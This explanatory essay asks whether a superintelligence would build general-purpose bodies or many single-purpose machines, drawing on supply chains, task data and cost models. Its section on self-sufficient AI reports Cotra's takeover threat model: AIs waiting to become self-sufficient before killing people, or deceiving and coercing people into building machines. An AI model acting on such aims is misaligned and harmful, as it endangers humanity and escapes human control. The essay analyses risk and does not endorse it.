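# Would a superintelligence need a general-purpose body, or build many single-purpose machines?

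## The question and the terms it uses

An artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computers, which can move almost nothing by themselves. To change the physical world, or to keep running without people, it would need machines to mine ore, put up buildings, generate power, cool its chips and repair all of these. Writers on the future of AI disagree about what those machines would be. Some expect enormous numbers of robots of one general form, often with arms, legs and hands like a person's. Others expect something closer to a present-day car plant or open-pit mine, where many different machines each do one job and software coordinates them. Several expect a mixture but disagree about the proportions.

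The dispute is mostly about engineering and cost, but the answer affects estimates of how fast an economy without human workers could grow and how long AI systems would continue to depend on people. While that dependence lasts, a hostile AI could not kill everyone without also ending itself.

### Minds without bodies

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could serve wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Many definitions have followed, and they differ on whether to include manual work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, compared two of them in January 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable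 work", which on a plain reading includes bricklaying. Wikipedia's definition mentions only cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues divide intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and include movement only as one kind of output, alongside speech and text.

Here, AGI means an AI that can do the cognitive work that humans do. This definition is more useful for a question about bodies than one that includes physical tasks, since an AI that could do all physical work by definition would already have whatever machines it needed. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, treats leaving out physical tasks as a value judgement that ranks mental work above manual work, which may be a fair complaint about research priorities. *Physical AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "Physical AGI", for a system that can act across many tasks, places and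 bodies without a redesign for each, so even there the generality belongs to the controller and not to one robot.

A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. This wording follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, quotes him in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* to stress that AGI is a much lower bar. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) compare superintelligence with large organisations of people instead of individuals. They leave robotics out of their scope, but say in a footnote that the interfaces through which an AI acts on the world "will also matter greatly". They also warn that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might not be able to rearrange matter at will with microscopic robots. On either definition, a superintelligence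 could exist in a data centre and own no machinery except the servers.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that would be cleverer than a Nobel laureate in most fields and would run as millions of copies. It "does not have a physical embodiment", he writes, but it "can control existing physical tools, robots, or laboratory equipment through a computer", and in theory could design robots for its own use. To the objection that such an AI could never seize control, he replies that it could take over machines such as self-driving cars or build a fleet of robots, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. This last point shows that an AI could have large effects without a body, but not that it could manage without people, since people would be doing the physical work.

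A general mind and a general body are therefore separate things. A crane driver has a general mind but operates a very narrow machine. The humanoid robots now on sale are closer to the reverse. They have arms, legs and a wide range of possible movements, but Cotra thinks they are held back mainly by poor control. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a mind good enough for every remote job could learn to run most machines. Remote work includes mechanical engineering and animation, so an AI that could do all of it would have mastered spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and learning on the job. A person with those skills can operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months. Binder admits that the hardest case is dexterous work with quick adjustments of force, where large models react too slowly to steer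 directly and a faster controller has to take over. If he is right about the rest, a superintelligence could operate either a humanoid or a haul truck, and its intelligence alone gives no reason to expect one over the other.

Researchers in *embodied cognition* have long held that thinking grows out of moving and sensing. The strong form of the view, which the survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) sets out, is that AI can reach human-level general intelligence only in a system tied to a physical body. Rolf Pfeifer, when he directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Zurich, told the journal *EMBO Reports* that "There is no algorithmic ether in which brains arise", a remark also quoted in New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?* Giulio Sandini, a bioengineer at the University of Genoa, said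 that a machine with human-like intelligence would have to gather its own experiences, as children do. These claims concern how a mind develops, whereas the question here is what a superintelligence would build once it exists. Even if the strong claim is true, and any superintelligence will have had a body at some stage, one can still ask what machines it would make next. A robot that learned about the world by handling apples would have no particular reason to mine copper with the same hands. The strong claim has also become harder to defend. Genewein and colleagues list, among results from AI systems, a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. But the claim has not been refuted, since Cotra still found AI agents behind people at learning on the job.

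### Three arrangements of machines

An *actuator* is any part, such as a motor, valve or gripper, that lets a controller move or change something physical. Every machine discussed here combines actuators, sensors and a frame, and the disagreement is over how many kinds of combination a superintelligence would use.

A *general-purpose body* is one robot form, built in many copies, that can do most physical tasks. A *single-purpose machine* does one task or a few closely related ones, such as a haul truck, a chiller, or a taping head that wraps bundles of wire. In August 2026, the economist David Friedman illustrated the difference with his self-driving Tesla, which he could replace with a robot chauffeur driving an ordinary car. The Tesla is the better design for driving, but it sits in the carport most of the time, while the chauffeur could use those hours to garden, cook and mind children.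 Friedman concludes that a robot for one purpose should take whatever shape suits the job, but that it might make sense for a robot with many purposes to look like a person.

A *humanoid* is a general-purpose body shaped roughly like a person, so that it fits places and tools made for people. People often confuse the two terms, but a machine with wheels, a lifting column and three arms could do most of what a janitor or an electrician does without looking like a person. OODA Loop's *Why would anyone want a humanoid robot?* excerpts an opinion piece that answers "Probably not" to whether a superintelligence would pick a human form, because two-legged walking is an evolutionary kludge. That argument counts against legs but doesn't apply to other general-purpose bodies.

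In a *mixed system*, single-purpose machines do most of the work and some general-purpose bodies do the rest. Much of the argument is about what ratio of the two a superintelligence would end up with, because an economy with one humanoid for every ten specialised machines is different from an economy with one for every ten thousand.

Generality also comes in degrees. Cotra points out that a self-driving car copes with far more variety than a factory robot of the last century, but it can only drive. The industrial robot arm is harder to classify. It can make a wide range of motions and carry grippers, grinders or welding torches. Millions are in service, but most repeat one programmed motion in a fixed cell because, as Binder observes, they cannot sense and respond to what is in front of them. Much of their narrowness therefore comes from how they are controlled, and a capable controller would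 make the same arm somewhat more general without any change to its hardware.

### What it would need, choose and start with

Writers who seem to contradict each other about robots are sometimes answering different questions. One question is whether a superintelligence would *need* general-purpose bodies because no possible set of single-purpose machines could do some indispensable job. Another is whether it would *choose* them, which depends on how they compare with single-purpose machines in cost and speed. General-purpose bodies could be unnecessary in principle and still be the cheapest way to do odd jobs, or they could be essential for a few awkward repairs and used for nothing else. A third question is what it would *start with*, which depends on what already exists: human workers, machines designed by people, and buildings with doors, ladders and crawl spaces of human size.

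In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss what it would take for machines to do everything that people now do for AI. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, says that to replace people altogether "you're going to need humanoid robots". But he expects firms to keep buying specialised machines, because a simpler robot that costs less and breaks down less can do 90% of a task if a person sets the box of parts beside it.

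Cotra expects "a heavy dose of general-purpose robotics", by analogy with mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time with special methods, and then very broadly trained models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. She thinks physical work will follow the same course, with specialised machines doing the easier tasks and general ones doing the mining, construction and repair that are left. The analogy supports general control more strongly than general bodies, because broadly trained models run on much the same hardware whatever the task, while a robot that lifts steel beams and one that splices cable face different physical demands.

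Binder defends a mixed system. By his count, only about a third of the tasks in an economy that builds its own machines require movement and manual dexterity. He would use robot arms and simple manipulators for the factory tasks in that third, and reserve "somewhat-humanoid bodies" for most installation, maintenance and repair. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, comes closest to favouring single-purpose machines. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, he describes humanoids as a retrofit for the jobs people still do in existing factories, and expects the larger change to come from AI that designs new specialised machines quickly. On that view, a civilisation's versatility would come from its design offices and machine shops, and no single robot would need to be very versatile.

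Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote about an "industrial explosion" for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, expect that AI systems will begin by directing human workers and that robots will take over later. This is compatible with either Drexler's end state or Lee's. A superintelligence might begin with people, buy humanoids for a decade because the world's equipment suits human hands, and stop using both once it had rebuilt the equipment.

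### Self-sufficient AI

A *self-sufficient AI* is a set of AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand itself with no human labour. The idea comes from Cotra, who imagines every human suddenly dropping dead. The AIs are self-sufficient if they could then "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". They would have to repair and eventually replace their power stations, chips and buildings. To make more copies, they would eventually also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them.

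The definition depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. Cotra gives the example of AI systems that could run every part of this chain while people still build and maintain the power plants by hand. If those people died, the AIs might struggle to make the necessary robots before the grid failed. Cotra considers the definition's dependence on deployment a merit, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can. Lee doubts that automation would happen so quickly, and their forecasts differ by decades.

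Cotra studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and self-sufficiency matters to her because it bears on the risk of extinction. If AIs killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, she writes, they would "be taking themselves down with us". An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have to wait, or first secure the machines it needed. The argument has limits, some of which she states herself. AIs might gain lasting control over the world while people still did essential physical work, or become self-sufficient by deceiving or coercing people into building what they lacked. The argument also applies only to AIs that care about their own survival. An AI without that aim, or a person using one as a weapon, could cause a catastrophe regardless of whether anyone would be left to repair the power lines.

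The definition doesn't specify the shape of the machines. Cotra allows that small, self-replicating, partly biological devices might arrive before robots are good enough, which would make the choice between humanoids and haul trucks largely irrelevant. If the machines are of ordinary size, though, self-sufficiency requires much more of them than a business does. A firm that automates 99% of a job and hires someone for the rest has done very well. Lee's example of the remainder is a mine in Chile, where somebody has to be on site to do what the robots can't. With nobody left to hire, a machine would have to do that last 1% too, or the AIs would have to find a way to do without it.

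## The physical work that AI systems would need done

A data centre depends on a long supply chain of mines, furnaces and factories, and an AI that wanted to do without people would have to keep all of them running. The chain from quartz to a running server is a useful example, because AI systems run on silicon chips and would eventually need new ones. Data centres also depend on supply chains for copper, steel, concrete and fuel.

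### From quartz to a running server

The chain starts with two kinds of rock. Ordinary quartzite becomes the silicon itself, and Schnebele (2026) judges in *Silicon*, a US Geological Survey summary, that the world has enough for many decades. A much purer quartz goes into the crucibles in which manufacturers later melt the silicon, and few places have it. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, describes how two companies around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, produce it. They crush, wash, scrub and sort pegmatite, a rock that also contains feldspar and mica, then remove most of the remaining impurities with further physical, chemical and heat treatment. Machines do nearly all of the heavy work. The Quartz Corp, which extracts ore in the Appalachian Mountains, illustrates its account of the process with one person at a microscope and another at a packing station.

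The American Ceramic Society estimates that Spruce Pine supplies 70 to 90% of the quartz for these crucibles, and warns that advanced chip production would halt within months if shipments stopped. Judging by Goodin's figures, chipmakers could probably work around a stoppage at a higher cost. China announced more than 35 million tons of quartz reserves in 2025, though early tests showed lower purity than Spruce Pine's. Factories can also grow quartz crystals for about $200 a kilogram, compared with at most about $12 for natural quartz.

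Haul trucks do the carrying in the large open-pit mines that supply much of the world's copper and iron ore. In April 2026 Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck, which carries 290 tonnes, according to International Mining's *Komatsu commissions 1,000 autonomous ultra-class trucks* (2026). A robot that carried 20 kilograms at a time would have to make 14,500 trips to move one such load. Pitts (2026) reports that Komatsu's driverless trucks have moved over 11.5 billion tonnes in total, and that the mining company Freeport-McMoRan has converted a fleet of 33 trucks at its Bagdad mine in Arizona. Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* mentions retrofit kits for its own trucks, in a range that carries between 190 and 370 tonnes. A retrofit adds sensors and a controller and leaves the truck much as it was, so nobody has had to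 build a robot that can sit in the cab. People still service the trucks and deal with whatever the software can't handle.

Producers generally make silicon metal in submerged-arc furnaces, as USGS's *Silicon Statistics and Information* explains. Electrodes heat a mixture of quartz and carbon until the carbon takes the oxygen out of the quartz, leaving liquid silicon and carbon monoxide gas:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

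These furnaces are big. SMM's *Ningxia Haiseng Starts Operation of New 33,000 KVA Silicon Metal Submerged Arc Furnace* (2024) describes one in China rated at 33,000 kilovolt-amperes, roughly the supply that two thousand or more AI servers would need. The German chemical company Wacker spent about €100 million and two and a half years on a new silicon plant at Holla in Norway, according to *WACKER Starts Up New Silicon-Metal Production Facility in Norway*. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology's profile of the site, *Wacker*, which seems to predate this expansion, lists about 180 employees and an output of about 50,000 tonnes of silicon a year. That is nearly 280 tonnes per employee, so the furnaces do most of the work, but the site still needs a sizeable workforce.

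Some of those people work at the tap-hole, the opening near the base of the furnace through which the liquid silicon drains. *The tapping process in silicon production* (Tveit, Andersen and colleagues, 2014) draws on experience at the Norwegian producer Elkem. The silicon comes out at more than 1,500°C, and burning gas can leave the hole at about 50 metres a second in a jet over three metres long. Slag and freezing silicon clog the hole, and workers clear it with wooden rods, oxygen blown through a hollow metal rod, or zinc slugs shot into it. If they don't keep it open, silicon collects inside the furnace and reacts with the other materials there, which lowers the yield. The paper lists burns, crush injuries and dust among the dangers, and mentions that plants had begun to use simple automated tapping equipment. Either a humanoid or a purpose-built ram on rails could presumably hold the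 rod.

Chemical plants then refine the metal into polysilicon, which is pure enough for chips. This refining is difficult. Schnebele records that one American plant announced at the end of 2024 that it would stop making polysilicon, after failing to meet its customer's requirements for quality and volume.

In the next step, a machine melts the polysilicon in a quartz crucible at over 1,400°C, dips a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pulls it upwards while turning it, so the silicon solidifies into a cylindrical ingot. Each crucible can be used only once, so an AI making its own chips would need a continuing supply of them. The American Ceramic Society describes the people who run the process as craftsmen who learn from master growers and take a long time to become good at it. Their skill seems to lie mainly in judging how the crystal is growing. An AI with enough sensors might learn to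 do this without a body, because the machine already does the lifting and turning.

Manufacturers slice the ingot into wafers and use lithography machines to print circuits on them with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the machines that use it. The patterns are thousands of times finer than a human hair, too fine to draw by hand. People do more of the work in the rest of the plant. *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (2023) describes US chip makers as still relying on a good deal of labour. It also reports that manual tasks raise error rates, which gives manufacturers a reason to automate even where wages are low. These findings are three years old, and newer plants may need fewer staff.

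The finished chips go into servers. The first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a server with eight AI processors as its unit. Each server costs about $275,000 and draws about 12 kilowatts. The building, cooling, power equipment and networking add roughly 60% to that price. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which chillers move out of the building. Turbines or solar panels generate the power, and transformers change its voltage. Software can already adjust much of this equipment, but people still lay the cables, swap failed parts and service the pumps.

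The large machines in this chain do one job each for physical reasons, and better control would not change that. A furnace has to be large because a small quantity of hot material loses heat too quickly through its surface. A haul truck has to carry hundreds of tonnes, and the strongest industrial robot arms lift about 2.3 tonnes. A lithography machine has to position a wafer far more precisely than a jointed limb can, and a chiller has to compress a refrigerant, which arms don't help with. A humanoid could open the tap-hole or change a pump seal, but it could not replace the furnace or the chiller. Writers who expect a great many humanoids do not claim otherwise. When Lee says that replacing people altogether will take humanoids, he means that they would replace the workers, not the trucks and furnaces.

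The live dispute is therefore about the work between the machines: feeding them, joining them together, checking them, and fixing them when they break.

### How much of that work needs hands

Binder's main aim was to estimate how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work, but the mix of industries he calculated also shows which kinds of work it would contain. He starts with input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The latest full set covers 402 industries and describes 2017 because, Binder explains, the tables take years to compile. He replaces each industry's workers with enough robots and computing power to do the same work. Then he calculates which mix of industries would let the economy grow fastest if it used all its output to make more machines and buildings.

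It looks very different from today's economy. Construction goes from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Binder cautions that these shares use present-day prices, which would shift a great deal, so they give only a rough idea of the proportions. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear, and waiters, teachers and doctors go with them. Whether a robot could do those jobs has no bearing on whether machines could build more machines. (It would matter a great deal to any people still living in that economy, of course.)

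Binder next works out which occupations the remaining industries employ. He divides each occupation into activities using O*NET, a US government database that describes what workers in each job do. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorts the activities into five categories by what a machine would need to take them over.

More than half of the work could either be dropped in an automated economy or done remotely by a person. The remote work is mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. These jobs are somewhat less likely than US jobs overall to require a bachelor's degree, and much less likely to require a graduate degree. An AI could do all of the remote work from a data centre.

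Another 6% consists of operating machines such as cars and cranes, where the person contributes only perception and control. Driverless haul trucks automate one such job. People need at most several thousand hours to master even the hardest machines, and Binder expects an AI of comparable ability to learn much faster.

Perception, which means reading an instrument, measuring a part, or looking at something and judging it, makes up 8%. Binder would install sensors throughout the plant and have AIs interpret the readings centrally. For readings that require moving around, he suggests a cheap drone or a four-legged robot, neither of which would have to handle anything.

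That leaves 33% that requires movement and manual dexterity. To see where this work happens, Binder weights each occupation by its number of workers and by the fraction of its tasks that are manual. Fifteen occupations account for 56% of the manual work. Factory jobs make up half of it, and he considers them the easiest to automate, because engineers can design a factory to remove sources of variation. Field work makes up 32% and happens outdoors on unstructured sites, where machines have to move around and withstand the weather. The other 18% is maintenance and repair, which comes to about 6% of all the labour in the economy. Breakdowns are irregular, and fixing them often means working in cramped spaces around existing equipment. Binder says these classes are approximate, since factory workers also repair machines and much of maintenance work is routine servicing.

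If the figures are roughly right, the choice between general and single-purpose bodies applies to about a third of the labour. Half of that third takes place in factories, where Binder would mostly use robot arms. The case for general-purpose bodies is strongest in the other half, on building sites and in repairs, which is about a sixth of all the labour.

Even that sixth is a share only of the work that people still do. O*NET describes workers' tasks, so a furnace's smelting and a truck's hauling appear only as minding the furnace or driving the truck. If we counted tonnes moved or energy used, the share of physical work that depends on hands would be tiny.

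### How far to trust the figures

Binder sorted the work into categories using his own judgement, and he acknowledges its weak points. For construction, he says a rigorous approach would grade each task on a scale from already demonstrated to truly hard, which he has not done. He relies instead on a general impression that the remaining work is coarse and heavy and that machines can supply the force.

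In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored 19,000 O*NET tasks on criteria such as how much they rely on tacit knowledge and how much data exists about them. Management, science and engineering came out as most exposed to AI, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. This ranking matches Binder's view of which work is hardest, but it can't confirm his percentages, because Schaal scored the US labour market and not an economy devoted to building machines. The two also seem to differ about tacit knowledge. Schaal's index builds on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy, and uses tacit knowledge as one way to tell hard tasks from easy ones. Binder thinks an AI able to do all remote work would already be good at acquiring such knowledge, leaving only the physical difficulty.

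With a fixed body, each gain in intelligence seems to help less with physical tasks, until the body sets the limit. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* gives the example of a baseball batter who, even with an infinitely better brain, would still miss balls that are out of reach or too fast. This limit matters less for an AI that can choose its machines, just as people overcame the limits of their own strength by building haul trucks.

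The weights are also a problem because they come from an economy in which people do the work, using methods that assume people are on site. Binder makes the same point about production methods in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he strips out the equipment and services that exist only to accommodate workers. This could bias the breakdown of tasks in either direction. Much of the manual third might be unnecessary in a plant designed for machines, but counting workers gives almost no weight to a task that few people do, even when everything else depends on it. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's account, but the rest of the economy would eventually stop without it.

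The data are also from the US, while important parts of the supply chain are elsewhere. China produced almost 80% of the world's silicon materials in 2025, according to Schnebele, and ASML is Dutch. US tables therefore include little of the labour that goes into silicon materials or ASML's machines. Binder finds similar growth rates using tables for other advanced economies, but the share of work that needs hands could still differ.

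The most serious difficulty, at least for an AI that wanted to manage without people, is that a small share of tasks may be hard to automate. Binder guesses that if we had to automate everything today, we would fail at a few percent of tasks. The main ones are making repairs by feel in places nobody can see into and routing loose cables. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape wire, but none yet lays out a whole wiring harness, and servers, trucks and the robots themselves all contain wiring.

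He replies that the tasks left to people matter less than one would think. If people still had to do one task in 20, automation would free the workers who now do the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. He expects that AI systems would probably have found ways to automate the remaining tasks by then.

The last tasks may be unusually hard to automate. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when automation removes the simpler tasks from an occupation, the remaining work is more complex. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, objects to measures that add up the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, because they assume the tasks are independent. When tasks depend on each other, completing most of them doesn't necessarily produce most of the result. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent*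 adds that two occupations with the same average exposure to AI can look quite different, depending on whether that exposure is spread across the whole job or concentrated in a few tasks.

Tapping a silicon furnace, for example, would presumably count as factory work, the class that Binder considers easiest, though the tapping floor is hot, dusty and dangerous. Few people do it, so it would have almost no weight in his totals. But if nobody did it, the furnace would fill with silicon and stop working properly, however well the other machines were running.

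Binder's answer is reasonable for an economy that still has people in it, because freed workers could tap furnaces and route cables for years while engineers looked for a better method. A self-sufficient AI would have no such workers. It would need a separate machine for each job, a single body that could do both, or furnaces and servers designed so that neither job was needed.

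## When a single-purpose machine is cheaper than a general one

Manufacturers face a similar choice whenever they automate. They can buy a machine that does one job quickly and cheaply, or give the job to something more adaptable, such as a robot arm or a person. A factory that makes millions of identical bottle caps will have a machine that makes nothing else, while a jeweller who makes six rings a week will use hand tools. The main difference is volume, and a simple cost model shows how many units a manufacturer must make before a special machine is cheaper.

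### The break-even volume

Let F be the money a firm has to spend before it makes anything. F covers design, set-up and tooling, which means the moulds, dies, grippers and other parts that fit a machine to its job. Let c be the cost of each unit after that, including materials, energy, wear and the machine's time. Making n units then costs

F + c × n

A single-purpose machine tends to have a high fixed cost, F, and a low cost per unit, c. Someone has to design it for the job, and since it can't do anything else afterwards, its whole price counts toward F. A general machine has a lower F because its maker spreads the design cost over many customers, and its price is counted in c as a charge for the hours it spends on the job. Its c is usually higher because it works more slowly or carries joints and sensors that the job doesn't use.

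The single-purpose machine becomes cheaper in total once n passes the *break-even volume*:

break-even volume = (F_single − F_general) / (c_general − c_single)

Suppose a firm needs metal brackets. A special press would have fixed costs of $2,000,000 and then cost $1 per bracket. A robot arm with suitable tools would cost $100,000 to set up and then $5 per bracket. The press costs $1,900,000 more at the start and saves $4 per bracket, so it pays off after 475,000 brackets. For 50,000 brackets the arm is cheaper, at $350,000 against $2,050,000. For a million, the press is cheaper, at $3,000,000 against $5,100,000.

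These numbers are invented, but they show that the gap in unit cost matters as much as the fixed costs. When a general machine is very bad at a job, as a humanoid would be at hauling ore, the gap is so wide that a single-purpose machine is cheaper even at low volume. If each unit cost $500 on the general machine instead of $5, the single-purpose machine would pay for itself in fewer than 4,000 units.

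Many orders are much too small to justify a single-purpose machine. The Boston Consulting Group describes a Californian maker of plumbing fixtures with 72 employees and an order for 700 valves a month. At that rate, the firm would take more than 56 years to make 475,000 valves. It bought a light robot arm, with a base price of $34,000, to load and unload its existing milling machine around the clock. It filled the order in 11 days, and also used the arm to feed tubes into a bending machine.

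### If design becomes nearly free

Much of F is the cost of paying engineers to work out what the machine should do, draw it, simulate it, find out why the prototype jams, and redraw it. A superintelligence could presumably do this work for little more than the cost of running its chips, which is the starting point of the argument that it would favour specialised machines.

Suppose that $1,500,000 of the press's fixed cost is design and $500,000 is tooling, materials and physical tests. If AI cuts the design cost by 90%, F falls to $650,000 and the break-even volume falls from 475,000 to 137,500. Every job with a volume between those two numbers would then go to a special machine instead of an arm.

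Volumes would probably rise as well. An AI could reuse a finished design at every site that needed it, spreading the design work across, say, a thousand similar factories. The automated economy that Binder models puts its output into more machines and buildings, so it would need the same parts repeatedly. An AI that controlled the products could also standardise them, using one bracket where today's firms use dozens of slightly different ones. Each of these changes would push more jobs past the break-even volume, even if F stayed the same.

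A human designer with only a week will often settle for a standard machine that does the job adequately, whereas an AI with no shortage of designers could look for the best machine every time. Drexler's expectation that AI will design new specialised machines quickly fits this reasoning. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) also supports it, saying that machines would probably be much more efficient if they didn't have to suit people.

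Even if the design cost nothing, the $500,000 of tooling and tests would keep the break-even volume at 100,000. A person or machine would still have to cut the dies, pour the foundations and run the equipment until it fails. Simulation can replace some of the testing where engineers understand the physics well, but finding a crack that forms after 200,000 strokes may require running the press for that many.

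Physical set-up also takes time. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that converting a car plant to a new product takes 6 to 10 months in the US, and that a new factory in China takes at least 6 to 9 months. They attribute most of the difficulty to the production line rather than the building, because firms have to install and qualify precision equipment and develop the process. They assume that human engineers are in charge. A superintelligence might well be quicker, but it would still have to wait for the machinery to arrive and pass its tests.

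Tooling can get cheaper too. Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020), who interviewed manufacturers for a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), mention a large electronics company that 3D-prints cheap grippers for particular parts. This example doesn't clearly favour either kind of machine, because the gripper is specialised but the arm that holds it is general. The firm pays a small F for the gripper and can use the arm for other jobs.

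### What it costs to put a robot to work

Lower thinking costs would help the general machine too. Industrial robot arms are flexible hardware, but Sanneman and colleagues report that classic industrial robots pay off mostly for very large manufacturers making large quantities of a single item. A robot set up for one task is difficult to repurpose, and changing an assembly process often means reprogramming the robots or even overhauling the whole line. In the formula, robot arms have had an F closer to that of a special machine.

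The reason is *integration*, the work of choosing a robot and its accessories, installing and programming it, and connecting it to the equipment around it. According to BCG, a complete spot-welding robot system in US car plants cost an average of $182,000 in 2005 and $133,000 in 2014, not adjusted for inflation. Robot hardware and software made up only about a quarter of the total. The cost of systems engineering, which covers installation, programming and integration, fell from $81,000 to $46,000, accounting for $35,000 of the $49,000 saving. Sensors, displays and safety barriers together typically cost more than the robot.

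These figures are more than ten years old, but later work describes much the same problem. Tola (2024) wrote her doctoral thesis, *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration*, with a Danish firm that had carried out more than 400 integrations. She reports that integrating robots often costs more than the hardware and can take days, months or even years, partly because of missing standards and poor documentation. The Robot Report quotes a large integrator from the MIT research as saying that "robots are now inexpensive, but integration is not". *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, a 2026 survey, still lists system cost and integration among the barriers to adoption. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, the large majority of industrial robots in service follow scripts or are steered remotely by a person. So AI has not yet removed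 the integration cost.

Binder expects general-purpose machinery to become worth building once an AI can control it directly, because programming an arm's motions in advance has come "at massive cost". Part of Tola's thesis supports this view. She built a program that checks whether a robot and its accessories are compatible, which reduces the need for experts. Superintelligence would make this kind of checking less expensive.

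BCG's breakdown suggests that free systems engineering would have cut the welding system's 2014 cost by only about a third, to about $87,000. Some of that engineering was physical installation, which wouldn't become free. But a plant with no people in it could save money by doing without most of the safety barriers.

The general machine's unit cost could also fall. BCG put the running cost of a welding robot at about $8 an hour, including installation and maintenance spread over five years. A flexible "generic" system cost about $28, slightly more than a human welder at $25. The two systems did different jobs in different industries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that flexibility was expensive in 2014. BCG expected the $28 to drop below $20 by 2020. Better control should lower it further, because a robot that makes fewer mistakes and needs less supervision produces more per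 hour. One manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that "collaborative robotics is slow-motion robotics", because safety standards limit how fast a robot may move near people. Robots working where there are no people would not face that limit.

The table continues the bracket example, starting with the original figures and adding one change at a time.

| Change | F_single | F_general | c_single | c_general | Break-even volume |
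|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $1 | $5 | 475,000 |
| AI designs the special machine cheaply | $650,000 | $100,000 | $1 | $5 | 137,500 |
| AI also programs and integrates the arm | $650,000 | $20,000 | $1 | $5 | 157,500 |
| Better control lowers the arm's unit cost | $650,000 | $20,000 | $1 | $3 | 315,000 |
| It lowers it further | $650,000 | $20,000 | $1 | $2 | 630,000 |

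Cheaper integration alone makes little difference, because the arm's fixed cost was already small. The arm's unit cost matters much more. If good control lowers it to $2, the break-even volume is higher than it was before AI changed any of the costs, even though the press is much cheaper.

Whether that could happen depends on why the general machine costs more per unit. A superintelligence could remove most of the gap if it comes from clumsiness, downtime and human supervision, but not if the cause is physical. For example, a taping head goes round a bundle of wires faster than any hand, and a press forms a bracket in one stroke where an arm has to bend it several times. I'd guess that the gap is mostly removable for light assembly and loading machines and mostly physical for bulk processing, but BCG's figures don't separate the two causes.

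The model also assumes that the firm will want the same bracket for the whole run. If that assumption is wrong, a general machine has an advantage because the firm can give it other work.

### Learning curves

So far the machines themselves have had fixed prices, but the price of a machine usually falls as factories make more of them. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern for aeroplanes. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the usual formula:

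Y = aX^b

Here X is the number of units that factories have made so far, Y is the average cost per unit, and a is the cost of the first one. The exponent b is negative, so each time X doubles, cost falls by the same percentage, called the *learning rate*, which equals 1 − 2^b. For Wright's aeroplanes it was about 20%, according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), which makes b about −0.32.

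At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost per unit by 20%. Going from a thousand units to a million takes about ten doublings, so a body would cost about a ninth as much after a million units as after a thousand.

Unit costs fall as more copies of a design are made, which is probably the best cost argument for general-purpose bodies. A superintelligence that needs a million machines for a thousand different jobs could build a thousand copies of each of a thousand designs, or a million copies of one design. If the first unit of every design cost the same, the single design would end up nine times cheaper per machine. It could then be several times slower than the specialized machines and still compete. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses the same arithmetic to argue that a thousandfold increase in output would cut the cost of a humanoid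 about tenfold.

The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which nobody seems to know for robots. Todd mentions estimates of 5 to 40% across industries and treats 20% as a reasonable middle value. Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy data for robots, so they collect estimates from related sectors of how many doublings it takes to halve a cost. These range from one to ten for chemicals and from two to ten for energy, with about three for the economy as a whole. A 20% rate also takes about three doublings to halve a cost, so Todd's figure is in line with the economy-wide estimate.

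Other estimates of how much costs fall with each doubling of production are lower. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013), which covers a proposed particle accelerator, estimates that component costs would fall by roughly 5 to 15% per doubling. For one component, it assumes 10% for labour but only 5% for materials. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) uses 20% for factory-made modules and 10% for the supporting equipment and construction around them. It also notes that nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide as countries built more of them. The millionth body would cost about a third as much as the thousandth if costs fell 10% per doubling, and 60% as much if they fell 5%.

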